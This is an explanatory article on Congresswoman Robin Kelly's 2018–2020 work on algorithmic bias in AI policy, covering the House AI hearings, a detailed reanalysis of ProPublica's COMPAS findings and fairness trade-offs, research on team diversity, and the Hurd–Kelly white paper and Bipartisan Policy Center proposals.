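# Robin Kelly on algorithmic bias and equity in AI policy

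## Who is Robin Kelly, and what did she argue about AI bias in 2018?

Robin Kelly is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. She has represented the second congressional district of Illinois since April 2013. The district runs from the South Side of Chicago through the city's southern suburbs and into Kankakee County, and about half of its residents are Black. Since 2018 she has argued that policy on artificial intelligence (AI) must address discrimination by computer systems and the effects of automation on workers. She came third in the March 2026 Democratic primary for the US Senate and will leave the House when her term ends, which Ballotpedia's *Robin Kelly* lists as January 3, 2027.

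Kelly trained in psychology, counseling and political science. According to the Congressional Directory's *Illinois* (2018), she worked as community affairs director in the suburb of Matteson, sat in the Illinois legislature from 2003 to 2007, and then served as chief of staff to the state treasurer and as chief administrative officer of Cook County. In 2018 she served on the House committees on Foreign Affairs and on Oversight and Government Reform. She was the ranking member, or senior member from the minority party, of Oversight's Subcommittee on Information Technology. She had also held that post in the previous Congress, according to the Office of Congresswoman Robin Kelly's *Full Biography*. Between February and April 2018, she and the subcommittee's chairman, Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a degree in computer science, led three hearings on AI.

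Kelly also chaired the Congressional Black Caucus's Health Braintrust, as the Office of Congresswoman Robin Kelly noted in a release that February. Much of her earlier work on technology concerned hiring. The Congressional Black Caucus' *#CBCTECH2025* describes a drive the caucus started in May 2015 to bring more African Americans into the technology industry, and Kelly co-chaired the bipartisan Diversifying Tech Caucus, which the startup policy group Engine launched. In September 2017 she and two colleagues wrote to Facebook's chief executive about discrimination on the platform, especially in its advertising services. Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg then met the Black Caucus and promised to put an African American on the company's board. In January 2018 Kelly welcomed the choice of Kenneth Chenault in the Office of Congresswoman Robin Kelly's *Reps. Kelly, Cleaver and Watson Coleman Release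 Statement on Kenneth Chenault’s appointment* (2018), and added that much work remained. The complaint about how Facebook treated people had led, among other things, to a change in who helped run it, and a month later Kelly combined these two concerns in her argument about AI.

Algorithmic bias, the subject of that argument, means systematic differences in how a computer system treats or misjudges groups of people, often learned from skewed data. Suppose a city uses speech recognition software on its public information line. If most of the recordings the software learns from are of people with the majority accent, it will misinterpret other callers more often, even though nobody wrote a rule against them. Those callers will have to repeat themselves or will reach the wrong department. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, gave a similar example at the subcommittee's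 third hearing, on April 18. He advised testing such a system on the least represented people in the city. The transcript is part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018).

The definition leaves much open, as other witnesses showed that day. Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies founded with civil society groups, said bias could lie in the data, in the algorithm and the choices of the people who build it, or in the outcomes for communities who had no part in building it. Ben Buchanan, a Harvard researcher, suggested checking whether a system disproportionately affects a particular race, gender or social class, and warned that much of the work of detecting bias lies in first deciding what counts as bias.

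### The statement of February 14, 2018

Kelly made her case in her opening statement at the first hearing, printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). She began by saying that she expected AI to catch illnesses early and that self-driving cars made her nervous. She then discussed who builds AI systems and the people they are used to judge.

Her first premise was that AI already informs decisions that strongly affect people's lives. Banks were using it to decide who gets a loan, governments to decide who is eligible for public benefits, and courts to decide whether a person should go free. A bad bail recommendation can keep someone in jail for months. In her account, these stakes make bias a matter for Congress.

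The second premise was that "if the data provided is biased, the conclusions will likely be biased," since a system draws its conclusions from the examples it learned from. For instance, a lender's software that learns from past loan decisions can learn the prejudices of the loan officers who made them.

Kelly's third point was that black-box algorithms, whose reasons are hidden from both the people affected and the people using them, were making the problem worse. Her example was the risk scores that some judges consulted in sentencing and bail hearings. The news organization ProPublica had investigated these scores two years earlier and found them biased against African Americans. Kelly said the judges were relying on misinformation. A judge who sees only a score, without the reasons for it, has little chance of noticing that it is wrong.

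In the fourth step of her argument, she returned to hiring. A diverse workforce, she said, would likely account for biased data and replace it with more diverse data. She quoted the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, on the lack of gender and racial diversity in the AI workforce. She added that African Americans and Hispanics made up 11% of technology sector employees but 27% of the US population, and that women were about 18% of computer science graduates but only 11% of computer science engineers. She therefore proposed more transparency in the programs and a more diverse workforce to develop them.

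The hiring step is the weakest part of Kelly's argument. She cited no case in which a more diverse team had built a less biased system, and she acknowledged the uncertainty by saying "likely." A workforce that matched the population would have had about two and a half times as many Black and Hispanic employees as the 11% figure indicates. But that figure covers everyone in the sector, including people in sales and accounting who don't work with training data. Narrower counts are lower. Engine put African Americans and Hispanics together at one in 14 technical employees in Silicon Valley, and in a March 2019 statement to another subcommittee, Kelly cited a National Urban League figure of less than 5% for African Americans in the digital workforce (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019). These numbers show that both groups are underrepresented, but not how the software would change if more of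 them were hired.

Her two remedies also work on different timescales. A court could demand the reasons behind a risk score this year, but changing who studies computer science, gets hired and becomes senior enough to choose a dataset takes a generation, and today's systems will be long out of use by then.

### What the witnesses replied

Two of the four witnesses discussed transparency in their opening remarks, before Kelly had asked any questions. Charles Isbell, then an executive associate dean of computing at Georgia Tech, took a position close to hers. He said an algorithm should be inspectable in two ways. The data behind it should be available, because it is useful to know, for example, that a medical system learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. The system should also be able to explain its decisions, because telling an applicant why she is high risk is more useful and less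 open to abuse than telling her only that she is high risk.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, thought a law requiring transparency would be a mistake. Modern systems are statistical models built from millions or billions of examples, and how they work is hard to explain in terms a person can understand. He asked whether people would want their child diagnosed by a highly transparent system that is 80% accurate or a less transparent one that is 99% accurate. He preferred to encourage transparent algorithms without mandating them, and to regulate particular applications, such as self-driving cars and talking toys, rather than AI as a field.

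Etzioni's example works well for medicine, and most parents would choose the system that is 99% accurate. It is less relevant to Kelly's worry, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Suppose the opaque system examines 1,000 patients and gets ten of them wrong. If 50 of the patients belong to a group that barely appeared in its training data, and all ten errors are in that group, the system fails one in five of them and nobody else, but is still 99% accurate. Testing each group separately would reveal the problem without an explanation of how the system works, and Clark would recommend roughly that in April. Etzioni's objection is therefore a reason not to require explanations by law, but hardly a reason not to require tests.

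Kelly's questions were mostly about people. She first asked how much to spend on research, what Intel was doing to hire more women and people of color, and how schools could interest children in the field. Intel's Amir Khosrowshahi told her the company had diversity requirements in its hiring. Isbell said that the main limit on computing education was the supply of teachers, and that no amount of money would produce enough of them in time. Kelly then connected hiring to bias, asking which biases the witnesses had seen because of the lack of diversity.

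Ian Buck, a vice president at the chipmaker NVIDIA, did not accept the link. He said that AI is not biased as a technique and that the bias comes from the data. Some sources will always supply more samples than others, he said, and a good data scientist has to look for the imbalance. He also recommended traceability, meaning a record of how developers built a system, so that they can find the source of a bad decision. This idea is more limited than Isbell's, because a record kept inside the company helps its engineers fix a fault but doesn't help someone who was refused a loan unless a person outside the company can read it.

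Isbell agreed about data but put the wish to believe that technology is neutral ahead of it. He recalled that when he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in the 1990s, a friend working on face recognition told him he was breaking all of their software. The researchers had been taking pictures of people with much lighter skin than his, and their programs depended on assumptions that failed on his face. They worked around "the problem of me," as he put it, published their papers, and later made better algorithms.

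This was the closest any witness came to giving evidence for Kelly's fourth step. The fault was discovered because a Black researcher happened to work in the same laboratory. But it is one anecdote, and Isbell's own conclusion differed from Kelly's. He said that such biases can go unnoticed for decades, and that the way around them is to train people from the beginning to question where their data comes from and what they are assuming. That training would be for everyone, whatever their background.

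Etzioni responded by comparing the systems with the people who make these decisions now, who he said are often racist and sexist. He mentioned studies suggesting that judges rule differently when they are hungry. He argued that anyone who insists on bias-free technology will fail, and that the aim should be systems that improve on what exists and work alongside a human, so that each might catch some of the other's mistakes. Khosrowshahi added that human decisions aren't transparent either.

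This is the strongest reply Kelly got, because her statement contained nothing about how judges or loan officers decide without software. If they do worse than the software, removing it hurts the people she wanted to protect. But the reply also supports her call for openness, since nobody can know that a system does better than a biased human until someone has measured both, and measuring requires some of that openness. Kelly did not pursue the point and used her last question to ask whether the companies had internship programs. She also took up hiring outside the hearing. In May, she and three colleagues praised Amazon's board for changing its mind and accepting a rule on considering diverse candidates for director (Office of Congresswoman Robin Kelly, *Statement of Tech Accountability Caucus Co-Chairs on Amazon’s ‘Rooney Rule’ Reversal*, 2018).

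### The March and April hearings

Kelly did not raise bias again in the series after February. The second hearing, on March 7, covered federal agencies' use of AI. She opened with research funding, according to the transcript, which is also part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). She said President Trump's 2019 budget would cut research and development outside the Defense Department by 21.2%, and would leave the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic computing research, almost 29% below what it had actually spent in 2017. She warned that China was about to overtake the United States in research spending and was producing far more science and engineering students, and that hostility to immigrants was driving talent away.

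Kelly's 29% figure needs correcting because it apparently left out an addendum to the request. Later in the same hearing, James Kurose, who headed the foundation's computing directorate, told another member that the request with the addendum came to $7.5 billion, the same as the amount enacted for 2017. But Kurose supported her larger point when he said that his agency was spending $122 million on core AI research while turning down another $174 million in proposals that reviewers had rated competitive or highly competitive.

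Fairness was a minor topic in March, and mostly people other than Kelly raised it. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, asked how agencies were handling the ethics of AI and how the public could come to understand its decisions. John Everett of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, described a new program to make AI systems' decisions explainable, so that a system identifying a bird would point to the red crest and the striped wing. Kurose named fairness, accountability and transparency among the areas that deserved research money. Kelly came closest to the subject when she asked about recruiting. An official of the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, replied that minorities made up 39% of its information technology staff and women 33%.

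On April 18 the topic was public policy, and Kelly spoke about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. She began with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had improperly obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and the breach at the credit bureau Equifax. She said consumers needed and deserved new protections, whether from Congress or industry. She used her first round of questions to ask Buchanan about technical safeguards. One was differential privacy, which adds random noise to individual records so that no single person's answer can be trusted but the totals stay useful. Another was processing data on a person's own phone so that a company never collects it in one place.

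Kelly quoted two estimates of how automation might affect jobs. The McKinsey Global Institute had found that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany might need to find new occupations, and a 2013 Oxford study had put about 47% of US employment at risk from automation. She presented the Oxford figure as a sign that the effect might be larger than McKinsey's estimate suggested, but the two measure different things. A job can be "at risk" because a machine could do much of it, even if no one ever buys the machine. Her conclusion didn't depend on either number. She said Congress should begin to develop policies and legislation to help workers whom automation displaces, so that more of them share in the economic gains. She spoke of US workers in general and didn't connect the issue to race, though that would have been an obvious connection for her to make.

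She then asked which jobs would go first and what the country should invest in for the people who lose them. Buchanan expected repetitive work to go first, even when it takes some intellect, and driving jobs to go later. If people came to need fewer cars, he expected carmakers' suppliers to lose jobs too. In his opening remarks he had cited research by MIT economists showing that, in at least one instance, new jobs did not quickly replace the lost ones. Gary Shapiro, who led the Consumer Technology Association, was more optimistic. He said that many of the jobs that disappear would be unpleasant or dangerous, and that the country had millions of vacancies. He wanted to find out which retraining programs had worked and to revive apprenticeships. Clark said he could not tell her how many jobs a new industrial robot would eliminate in a manufacturing region, because nobody had built a good model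 of it. Without such forecasts, he said, the government could not know where to spend its retraining money.

Hurd returned to the subject of bias and asked Buchanan how to detect it. Buchanan answered that in many cases nobody was detecting it. Hurd then asked whether a system's decisions should always be explainable, and Buchanan's answer partly settled the February disagreement. He said there is often a tradeoff between how well a system performs and how well anyone can explain it, and that for a cancer diagnosis people might reasonably care only that it is right. Where bias is the concern, he thought explanations were vital, though often hard to get.

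Hurd's last major question was about software that predicts crime or advises on releasing prisoners. Clark urged extreme caution. Buchanan said that machine learning could act as "money laundering for bias," because prejudice goes in and comes out looking impartial. He recommended ProPublica's reporting, which Kelly had cited two months earlier, and objected that the systems used in sentencing are often proprietary. His objection concerns the second of two kinds of black box that Kelly had not distinguished in February. Some systems are opaque because their calculations are too complex to follow, and for those Etzioni's choice between accuracy and transparency can be real. Others are opaque because a company keeps them secret, and a court order to disclose them would not make them less accurate.

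## Does the evidence support her claims about biased algorithms?

Researchers can test two claims Kelly made in February 2018: that the risk scores some courts used were biased against African Americans, and that a more diverse workforce would make AI less biased. ProPublica released the data behind the first claim, and many researchers have reanalyzed it, but far fewer have studied the second.

### What ProPublica measured

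The scores came from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts and corrections departments. It rates a person's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. No question is about race, but some are about whether a parent ever went to jail or how many friends take drugs. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the May 2016 article that Kelly quoted, reported that Northpointe kept the calculation secret, so defendants could not find out what had raised their scores.

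ProPublica's reporters got the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release, and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for the 7,214 people with enough follow-up and groups medium and high scores as "higher risk."

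| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Predictive value of a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate covers only people who had no new arrest. COMPAS had labeled 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants. The false negative rate covers only people who did have a new arrest, and these errors favored white defendants. COMPAS had labeled almost half of the white defendants with a new arrest low risk.

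ProPublica also found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Age had a larger effect than race. Defendants under 25 were two and a half times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged defendants.

Kelly called the scores inaccurate as well as biased, and the claim of inaccuracy is easy to defend. Only 61% of the people labeled higher risk had a new arrest, and only 20% of those COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts the tool's maximum accuracy at around 65%, about the same as that of people with no criminal justice expertise. This partly answers Etzioni's point that the alternative to software is a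 biased human, though the people in that comparison weren't judges.

She went further, saying that judges were using this misinformation to hand out harsher sentences than appropriate. The Broward figures concern release before trial and don't record what any judge did with a score. For sentencing, ProPublica had individual cases. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw his scores, threw out the deal and gave him two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that without COMPAS. So a score did lengthen a sentence, but one case can't show how often that happened or whether it happened more to Black defendants.

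### Why Northpointe could also be right

Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. The bottom row of the table supports this. Of Black defendants given that label, 63% were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants. ProPublica answered that the tool looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classified as future criminals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both parties were right, and simple arithmetic shows how.

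Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A tool flags 500 people in A, of whom 300 reoffend, and 300 people in B, of whom 180 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the flags are correct and the tool catches 60% of the reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in A who would not reoffend, or 40%, compared with 120 of the 700 in B, or 17%. This difference arises because group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people and its wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend, even though nobody has set a harsher standard for group A.

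Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into a formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the predictive value of a flag, and FNR is the false negative rate. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 17%, for group B. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a flag has the same predictive value in both, an imperfect tool can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

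In Broward, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS's predictive value and the share of reoffenders it flagged had matched its overall averages in both groups, its false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in arrest rates alone would therefore produce much of the gap. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Some critics objected to ProPublica counting medium scores as higher risk, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained when only high scores counted.

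Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 30%, about 30% should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those cases. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so replacing COMPAS with a human judge who estimates risk would not remove the conflict.

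A court therefore has to choose between the two measures, and neither proof shows which is better. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score means different things for different groups, the person reading it has a reason to treat people with the same score differently. That is an argument for Northpointe's measure, while Chouldechova's penalty calculation supports ProPublica's. If a higher-risk label means 30 more days in jail before trial, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants spend on average 30 × (0.449 − 0.235), or about six, more days in jail than white defendants. Kelly was worried about people losing their freedom because of a wrong score, and the false positive rate is the right measure for that. Her claim holds on that measure, but she didn't mention that the tool did well on another.

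The claim also holds after correcting a mistake in ProPublica's data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the reporters had dropped people scored after April 1, 2014, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept those with a new arrest. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the sample and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, but it lowers the predictive values to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. This weakens Northpointe's defense, because a higher-risk label on a white defendant was wrong about half the time. By that measure, the label was, if anything, less reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants.

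### How Kelly and the white paper worded the finding

In the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, Kelly quoted ProPublica as saying that African Americans were twice as likely as whites to be "labeled a higher risk but not actually reoffend." She left out the word "almost," a small error, since the true ratio is 1.9. She kept the condition about not reoffending, which matters because the finding would be different if the figure covered a different group of people.

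ProPublica's figure of almost twice applies only among people who did not reoffend, but even its original sentence is easy to misread as describing all defendants. Of all Black defendants, 22% got a higher-risk label and then did not reoffend, compared with 14% of all white defendants, so the Black share was about one and a half times the white share.

Hurd and Kelly's white paper *Rise of the Machines* (2018) was less careful than Kelly's spoken version. It restored "almost" but no longer limited the comparison to defendants who did not reoffend. It said African Americans were "almost twice as likely as whites to be labeled a higher risk," and added that those with the label were later found not to have committed another crime. Taken literally, the addition is false, because 1,369 of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk label had a new arrest. The "almost twice" figure is off too,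 because COMPAS gave the label to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones, a ratio of 1.7. A reader who knew only the white paper would think that the tool was wrong about practically every Black defendant it flagged, which Northpointe could refute with a single number.

### Does a more diverse workforce build less biased AI?

Kelly was less consistent about hiring. A few sentences after her cautious "likely," she said that more transparency and a diverse workforce "will help decrease bias." The claim could mean that programmers from underrepresented groups write less biased code from the same data, that they notice bad data and find better data, or that a mixed team catches mistakes that each member would miss alone.

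Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the first of these directly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to predict people's math scores from biographical details like those on a job application. Most of the engineers were in a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data that left out some kinds of people in a realistic way, and another received data without that flaw. The other two groups received the flawed data with a reminder about bias, and one of them also received a plain-language guide to correcting it. The researchers then ran the engineers' programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, and on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

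The data made most of the difference. Engineers with better data produced less biased predictions, and about a third of the benefit came from their working harder when the data were good. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by making them less erratic. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it.

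This is good experimental support for Kelly's premise that biased data lead to biased conclusions. It also counts against the simplest version of her claim about hiring, though less than it may seem. Only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, which is too few to say much about them. More importantly, the researchers decided which data each engineer got, so no one could look for the "more diverse data" that Kelly had said a diverse workforce would use.

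The experiment did find one advantage in pairing men with women. Programs by two men tended to make the same errors, so averaging their predictions left those errors in place. The errors of a man's program and a woman's overlapped less, so more of them canceled out. That makes a mixed pair more accurate, but it isn't the same as treating groups more equally. The members of each pair had also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterward.

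Later studies have asked practitioners about team diversity. de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 professionals from four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diversity helped them spot bias, empathize with users and question discrimination, among other things. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) reports that practitioners regard a homogeneous team as a warning sign of bias, and that by diversity they mean experience and perspective as well as demographics.

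These accounts fit Isbell's story about the face recognition software that failed on him, and they describe team members noticing problems, which Cowgill and colleagues could not test. But they are opinions about teams and include no measurements of what the teams built. The company chose which projects to open up, and people in diverse teams who volunteer to talk about diversity may well think highly of it. A proper test would randomly assign people to mixed and homogeneous teams, let each team choose its own data, and compare the finished systems' errors across demographic groups.

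Kelly can argue for fairer hiring without claiming that it improves software. Jobs in technology pay well, and if qualified Black and Hispanic candidates are missing out on them, that is unfair to them. Joining the two arguments could let a company point to its hiring figures when someone asks about its software's error rates. On the present evidence, a lawmaker who wants less biased software should start with the data and with tests of the output.

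### Newer studies of the same scores

If data are the main source of bias, the data in the COMPAS dispute need a closer look, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests rather than crimes. Two recent studies reanalyzed the Broward records to examine this sort of problem. The scores date from 2013 and 2014, so the results don't show how the systems that employers, lenders and hospitals use today perform.

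Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested whether race itself affected the scores or was only correlated with factors that did. They used three methods. The first gave extra weight to people with combinations of traits that are rare in the data, such as older Black defendants, until the groups resembled each other. The second compared matched people who differed in race but not in recorded characteristics such as age. The third used many decision trees to sort people into similar sets and compared scores within each set. Depending on the method, Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. They also report that common types of prediction model add to the bias already in the data, and that mortgage data gave equivalent results.

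The 12% to 19% estimate is less certain than the agreement between the methods suggests. All three can only balance what the dataset records, and ProPublica had obtained people's scores and criminal records, not their answers to the questionnaire. If Black and white defendants with similar records gave different answers about jobs or housing, the estimated effect of race could include the effect of those answers. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving them out lowers accuracy. Scoring people on such things may itself be unfair, but that is a different complaint from the study's. Its result for Hispanic defendants is also puzzling. The study found that their scores were 5% to 9% higher than other people's, while ProPublica's regression on the same county's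 data found them less likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

The study's argument about arrests is more persuasive. There are reliable figures on who gets arrested, but not on who commits crimes. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a new offense, and the police catch 90% of offenders in the first and 60% in the second. The arrest rates will be 36% and 24%. A tool that predicts arrests well will rate people in the first neighborhood as riskier, and its predictive value will look fine. Other researchers, including Sam Corbett-Davies, have argued that equalizing error rates would somewhat reduce public safety, partly because Black defendants more often have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this reduction is measured in arrests, so some of it may not be real. The fairness measures still conflict mathematically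 when applied to arrests, but nobody knows how large the difference in actual offending is, or whether there is one.

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) report a result that partly contradicts Kelly's claim. They followed roughly 10,000 Broward defendants over time and compared Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had put in the same risk group. Over short periods they found no racial difference in new arrests. After about nine months a difference became detectable among people labeled low-risk, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores. ProPublica's counts show the direction of this difference, with 35% of Black defendants labeled low-risk having a new arrest within two years, against 29% of white defendants. Judged by arrests, then, COMPAS underestimated the risk of Black defendants in this group, which is the opposite of the error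 Kelly described.

Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and social support may explain the difference, and they want policies that go beyond improving the algorithm. Heavier policing of Black neighborhoods would produce the same pattern without any difference in behavior. The Broward data can't separate these explanations, which matters because each would need a different remedy. Help with rent would do little for someone whose risk of arrest comes from living on a heavily patrolled street.

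## What did Kelly and Will Hurd propose between 2018 and 2020?

In September 2018, five months after the last hearing, Hurd and Kelly issued their white paper. They then advised a think tank on four more papers, and in December 2020 the House adopted a resolution that drew on all this work. Each stage addressed bias and workers. Kelly had two remedies for bias, openness and a more diverse workforce, but the later documents did not always keep both.

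### The 2018 white paper

The white paper discusses four challenges: the workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use. Its main recommendation, however, is more federal money for research. Hurd and Kelly pointed out that China's research spending had grown by 200% between 2000 and 2015 and warned that US leadership in AI was no longer certain. They also wanted the Senate to pass a bill opening nonsensitive government data to the public, and they proposed a prize competition like DARPA's for self-driving cars.

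To address bias, Kelly and Hurd asked federal, state and local agencies that use AI for consequential decisions to ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable." They took the word "inspectable" from Isbell's testimony, which they quoted. They also encouraged governments to work with universities, nonprofits and companies on ways to find and remove bias.

Including state and local agencies mattered because most bail hearings take place in state and county courts. But the recommendation doesn't cover private companies, such as the banks Kelly had mentioned in February. It also doesn't specify who may do the inspecting, so a county could let its own staff read a vendor's manual and call its risk tool inspectable without showing defendants anything. Neither the white paper's summary nor its chapter on bias includes an enforcement body, a mandatory audit or a remedy for people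 whom an algorithm has misjudged. The chapter also omits workforce diversity.

On regulation in general, Hurd and Kelly wanted the government to first check whether existing rules adequately address a risk, and to consider changes only if they don't. Their model was the Clinton administration's hands-off policy toward the internet in the 1990s. They wrote that, at a minimum, a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products should come before any new regulation.

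That condition could be hard to meet, because agreeing on a standard can take years and companies that dislike the prospect of regulation can prolong the process by not agreeing. The standard would also measure the wrong thing for Kelly's purpose, since a lender's software can be secure against hackers and never malfunction but still turn down qualified Black applicants. Read literally, the white paper would delay a new rule against such discrimination until there was a standard that didn't address it.

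On workers, the white paper balances the McKinsey and Oxford estimates that Kelly had quoted in April with more reassuring ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had found that about 14% of jobs in its member countries were at high risk of automation. The consulting firm Deloitte had found, from 140 years of British census data, that technology created more jobs than it eliminated. Hurd and Kelly concluded that the future of work was uncertain and that the country should therefore invest more in education and retraining. They wanted agencies at every level to plan this with employers, unions and educators, and they wanted the federal government to start with its own staff. They noted that job losses could increase wealth inequality, but the workforce chapter doesn't discuss which workers are most exposed or how much retraining would cost. Deloitte's finding is also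 about the total number of jobs, which can grow even while some workers lose theirs and never find others that pay as well.

### The Bipartisan Policy Center's papers

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank that looks for policies both parties can support, began its technology work in late 2019 with the Hurd and Kelly project, according to its *BPC Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* (2023). Its president, Jason Grumet, said the project had held about half a dozen meetings and heard from more than 80 organizations and individuals. The center produced papers on the workforce, national security, research and ethics, and released the last of them on August 25, 2020, at an online event with both members. The event's transcript is on the center's page for *An AI National Strategy for Congress* (2020). The center wrote the papers "in consultation with" Hurd and Kelly, so the wording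 is not Kelly's, but she promoted the papers, and the center thanked both members for their guidance throughout the drafting.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI and Ethics* sets out five principles:

- The federal government should fund more research on bias, fairness and privacy in AI.
- It should encourage more diversity among people who work in AI, to help reduce unfair bias.
- It should encourage voluntary standards that give everyone common terms and best practices for fairness and bias.
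- Regulation should build on existing rules where possible and depend on how risky each use of AI is.
- Lawmakers should treat AI and privacy as separate subjects but take AI into account when they write privacy laws.

*Bipartisan Policy Center Calls for AI Regulation, Data Privacy Law* (2020), from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), gives more detail on the proposals. It lists a federal privacy law, funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop optional standards, and the public release of benchmark datasets, which are shared sets of test cases. If one contained enough photographs of dark-skinned people, for example, anyone could use it to check whether a face recognition program fails on them more often. Releasing these datasets is the most practical of the proposals on bias because it makes the kind of testing that Clark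 recommended in 2018 easier.

The Bipartisan Policy Center described bias by its causes and effects. In its example, a hospital uses AI to decide which patients get scarce resources, and the system becomes biased through its training data or design and so worsens existing inequalities. In later comments to NIST that restated much of the 2020 work, the center said it had found no consensus on what fairness, bias or privacy mean, and that no mathematical definition could fully capture fairness. It noted that many measures of fairness are incompatible, as in the COMPAS dispute, and suggested that NIST advise which to use in which setting.

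That is a sensible job for NIST, since a court may need a different measure from a bank. But if the standard is voluntary, the company or agency that uses the system still chooses the measure. Northpointe, for example, could have read NIST's advice and still judged COMPAS by predictive value.

The five principles restore Kelly's call for diversity, which the white paper had left out, but omit her call for inspectable systems, which it had kept. Kelly herself still supported openness. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New BPC Report Explores AI & Ethics*, she said that many of the deepest concerns about AI "relate to implicit bias and algorithmic opaqueness," and that the technology should be transparent and designed with diversity in mind from the start.

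### What Kelly and Hurd said at the event

An audience member asked how anyone could know that AI would not reinforce racism in mortgages, bail and criminal prosecution. Kelly answered that the country needed research on bias and fairness, a shared vocabulary, transparency, and "all kinds of people at the table." She expected some setbacks. She didn't propose a rule or a penalty. Earlier, when Grumet asked about mistrust of large technology companies, she said she wanted them to behave ethically and to diversify, which she thought would improve some of their decisions. She said that her job was to question them, but that Congress also wanted to be their partner.

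Hurd talked more about the law, and said he had learned this part from Kelly. He said that a bank teller may not discriminate when issuing a home loan, so an algorithm may not either, and that the government should enforce the laws it already has. To enforce them, he said, regulators such as the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) must understand AI well enough to notice when someone uses it to discriminate, and the congressional committees that oversee them must understand it too.

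This is a good answer about mortgages, where federal law already forbids discrimination. But a rejected applicant who doesn't know what counted against her has little reason to suspect discrimination, and a regulator who can't examine the software will struggle to prove it. Enforcing existing laws therefore depends on the inspectable systems that the white paper had asked for. Hurd's answer is weaker on bail, because no federal agency routinely checks the risk scores that county judges consult.

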